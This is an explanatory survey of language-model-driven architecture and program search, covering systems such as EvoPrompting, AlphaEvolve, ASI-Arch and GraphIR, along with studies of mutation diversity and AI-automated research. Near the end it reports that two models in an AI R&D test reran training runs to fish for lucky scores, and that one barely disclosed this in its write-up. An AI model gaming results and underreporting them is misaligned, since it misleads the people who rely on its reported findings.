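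GENIUS, which Zheng and colleagues released in April 2023, also uses a language model to search for architectures, but GPT-4 chooses from a fixed menu of layers or sizes instead of writing network code. This restricts the search to the options on the menu, a limit that EvoPrompting had removed. GPT-4 receives the accuracy of each choice and then proposes another. Zheng and colleagues found GENIUS effective when they compared it with established search methods, but they wanted to show that a simple prompt could make GPT-4 useful for this work, not to set a record.

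LLMatic, by Nasir and colleagues, kept EvoPrompting's open search space and added quality-diversity search. A language model writes variations of a network's code, and the program keeps the best network for each combination of width-to-depth ratio and amount of computation. These traits are crude, but a program can measure them for almost any design, which weakens Chen and colleagues' reason for avoiding quality-diversity algorithms. Nasir and colleagues reported competitive networks for CIFAR-10 after testing 2,000 candidates, not many more than EvoPrompting's 1,600 samples.

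### From networks to programs in general

Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied a similar loop to mathematics in December 2023, evolving one function at a time. Its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, can evolve entire codebases, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present it in *AlphaEvolve* as a coding agent for open scientific problems and engineering.

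An AlphaEvolve user supplies task instructions, a starting program and an evaluator program that scores candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows. The system draws earlier programs from a database and prompts from a pool, and language models write changes to the code. The evaluator scores the results, and only correct programs with high scores go into the database.

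AlphaEvolve differs from EvoPrompting in two main ways. Its prompts contain an expert's advice in plain language, while EvoPrompting's contained only code and metrics. It also keeps its database varied, either with islands (separate populations that evolve side by side) or with MAP-Elites, which groups programs by traits such as length and code complexity. Every program has a length, so using it avoids the difficulty of choosing traits. But length alone would not separate two networks of the same length that compute very different things.

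Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel (a low-level routine that carries out one operation on the chip) in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If both figures are right, the kernel had taken up only about 4% to 5% of the training time. A better way of scheduling jobs in Google's data centres also recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

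A saving of 1% is small, but it applies to one of the most expensive computations that Google runs. It also comes closer to self-improvement than anything in EvoPrompting, because AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini. However, a faster kernel only performs the same operation in less time and doesn't change the network's architecture.

In 2026 Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced the general release of AlphaEvolve as a commercial product on Google Cloud. Other groups had already built similar open-source systems, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve.

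*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, by Yixiu Liu and colleagues, returned to architecture search in July 2025 on a larger scale than EvoPrompting. In their system, ASI-Arch, language models proposed, coded and tested designs for linear attention, which needs less computation than the standard attention a Transformer uses to relate the words of a text to one another. The system ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 designs that Liu and colleagues call state of the art.

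That count does little to justify the comparison with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. With 1,773 attempts, some designs will beat a baseline by luck, which is also why EvoPrompting's 21 wins on CLRS are weak evidence. Part of each design's score also came from another language model's rating, and a high rating is easier to get than a good measured result.

### Do repeated mutations keep producing new designs?

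All of these systems rely on a language model to keep supplying new variations. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested whether a model does this when there is no selection. They gave a model a short program, asked for a mutated version, fed the result back in, and repeated this until they had 300 valid mutations. The programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a small language with commands for turning, moving and checking for walls.

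They counted the distinct programs and distinct skeletons in each chain. A skeleton is the structure that remains when a program's particular actions, directions and tests are blanked out. Swapping "left" for "right" makes a new program but not a new skeleton.

The main experiment ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 150 chains, with fifty wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct skeletons in 300 steps. As a baseline, Gurkan and colleagues used classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with random code. They then repeated four of the wordings 30 times each. The table gives the average number of distinct programs and skeletons per chain.

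| Instruction or method | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Include "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Make "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Restructure the program slightly | 44 | 16 |
| Apply "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical random mutation | about 270 | about 143 |

Most wordings led the model back to a few familiar structures, and one chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. Variety also depended on the model. With the same four wordings, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and wording only once, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

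The set-up makes repetition likely, because the prompt at each step contains only the current program, with no record of earlier ones, and requests a small change. The baseline also has an advantage that it would lack in Python, because a program can easily generate valid random code in this small language.

Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection can move a model away from its usual outputs. EvoPrompting's paired parents, moving target and varied temperatures probably help, but its results contain a possible sign of the same problem. Two of the five graph networks that Chen and colleagues chose to test were almost identical.

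### Showing the model the architecture as well as the code

A language model that edits a network's code has to work out which layers depend on which others and what input size each expects. A mistake produces a network that fails to run. In *GraphIR*, Liu and colleagues extract this information automatically and add it to the prompt. Their program analyses the code, runs the network on example inputs, and lists the network's layers, operations and connections, and the form of its input and output.

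They first tested whether the list helps a model understand a network, using 120 questions about how the parts of evolved networks depend on one another. The average score rose from 0.41 with the code alone to 0.50 with the list. This improvement is modest, and a score of 0.50 suggests that models often edit networks they only partly understand.

The effect on the search looks much larger. On the shuffled version of MNIST-1D, an OpenEvolve search of 100 iterations started from a convolutional network with 54.7% accuracy. It reached 59.1% with code-only prompts and an average of 71.6% over ten runs with GraphIR. However, the code-only figure comes from a single run, and its network had about 5,400 parameters, compared with an average of 28,700 for GraphIR's. Some of the gain may come from larger networks, which EvoPrompting's fitness score would have penalised.

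Another way of describing the code's structure, borrowed from general program analysis, reached 70.1% over three runs, which is within the noise of GraphIR's result. The experiment therefore supports giving the model some description of structure, but provides little evidence that GraphIR's is the best.

Liu and colleagues ran their search on the depth-first search task from CLRS, where plain OpenEvolve reached 32.5% and OpenEvolve with GraphIR reached 94.7%. The networks were similar in size, so size can't explain the difference. The hand-made Triplet-GMPNN had scored 47.8% on the same task. An evolutionary loop with a newer language model, Qwen3-Plus, therefore scored lower than the hand-made design when it had only the code to work from.

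### Does evolution beat repeated sampling?

In *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design with Large Language Models* (2024), Rui Zhang and colleagues tested whether evolving a language model's answers works better than repeated prompting alone, which might be enough if the model has already learned many good designs. Heuristics are rules of thumb for hard problems, such as packing items into as few boxes as possible. On four heuristic design problems, they found that evolutionary search made an important contribution. This agrees with EvoPrompting's results on MNIST-1D, where the full loop outperformed naive prompting.

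*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a newer study with a stronger model, gives a less simple answer for neural networks. It divides the work into three phases. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes up to eight networks at a time, receives their results, and tries again, for up to 160 evaluations. Next, the model turns the best network into a template with up to 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable parts. Finally, a conventional evolutionary search uses another 160 evaluations to look for the best combination of parts.

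The full system beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, which range from classifying satellite data to predicting the outcome of chess games. The network from the first phase, before any evolution, already beat them on ten, so most of the success came from the language model's own proposals.

To see what the final search added, Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six tasks. The table shows the average test error after the first phase and at the end. The *p*-value is the probability of an improvement at least this consistent if the final search made no difference.

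| Task | After the model's proposals | After conventional search | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 47.4% | 45.2% | 0.014 |
| CIFARTile | 10.3% | 9.1% | 0.042 |
| Chesseract | 36.6% | 34.6% | 0.005 |
| NinaPro | 8.1% | 8.2% | 0.633 |
| Language | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.862 |
| Darcy Flow (relative error) | 0.0057 | 0.0066 | 0.839 |

The search helped on three tasks and made the average slightly worse on the other three. With six tests, one p-value below 0.05 is fairly likely by chance, and only the Chesseract result would pass the usual stricter threshold of 0.05 divided by six. The final search also had 160 extra evaluations, so the table doesn't show whether the language model could have done as well with them. Jeong and colleagues checked this separately by giving both options the same total budget once the model's proposals had stopped improving. Switching to conventional search gave better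 networks for several combinations of task and model, but not for all.

Evolution itself seems to have contributed little. In the same slotted template, random search did better on three of the six tasks and evolution on the other three. Random search did far worse in einspace, a large hand-designed search space. On Chesseract, its error was 38.5% after 1,000 evaluations in einspace, compared with 33.5% after 160 in the template. Part of the template's advantage comes from the starting network it is built around, which already works well.

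These results don't contradict EvoPrompting's, because Claude saw the scores of its earlier proposals and wrote notes on what had worked. The first phase was therefore already a kind of search with selection, while naive prompting in EvoPrompting had no such feedback. The benefit in both cases may come from showing the model good earlier results, whether through an evolutionary algorithm or a running list of scores.

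### In what sense do models design models?

EvoPrompting used PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter model, to design much smaller networks. *GraphIR* reports that its CLRS networks averaged about 478,000 parameters, which makes PaLM about 130,000 times their size. None of the new networks became part of PaLM or helped to train it. Soft prompt-tuning did adapt PaLM's behaviour during the search, but people had designed that procedure.

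Neural networks had also designed other networks before 2023. *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* dates the practice to 2016. According to Jeong and colleagues, Zoph and Le were the first to show that a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning could find designs as good as hand-made ones, though this took an enormous amount of computation. EvoPrompting used a general model that had learned about networks from published code, instead of a small one trained only to design them.

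*Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), a list collected by Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, had 39 entries by October 2023, including GENIUS. Its definition covers any use of machine learning to improve a machine-learning system or its inputs, such as chips or training data. Both EvoPrompting and a model that rewrites prompts fit this definition, which is much broader than recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of a system builds a more capable successor.

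Architecture search is also among the easier parts of AI research to automate, because a program can score every attempt. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues more generally that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it is not.

Epoch AI's test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), covers more of the process. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline, each with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

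Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and Sol achieved only 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. The same error can occur in an evolutionary search without intent to mislead, because picking the best of hundreds of noisy scores favours networks that scored well by chance. Retraining the winners from new random starting weights and testing them on data the search never used guards against the error in both cases.

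Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of all by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. Neither model matched the original result, even though both showed signs of having memorised details of the method. The test covers only one invention, a training method rather than an architecture, but it suggests that implementing a known idea can be as hard as coming up with a new one.
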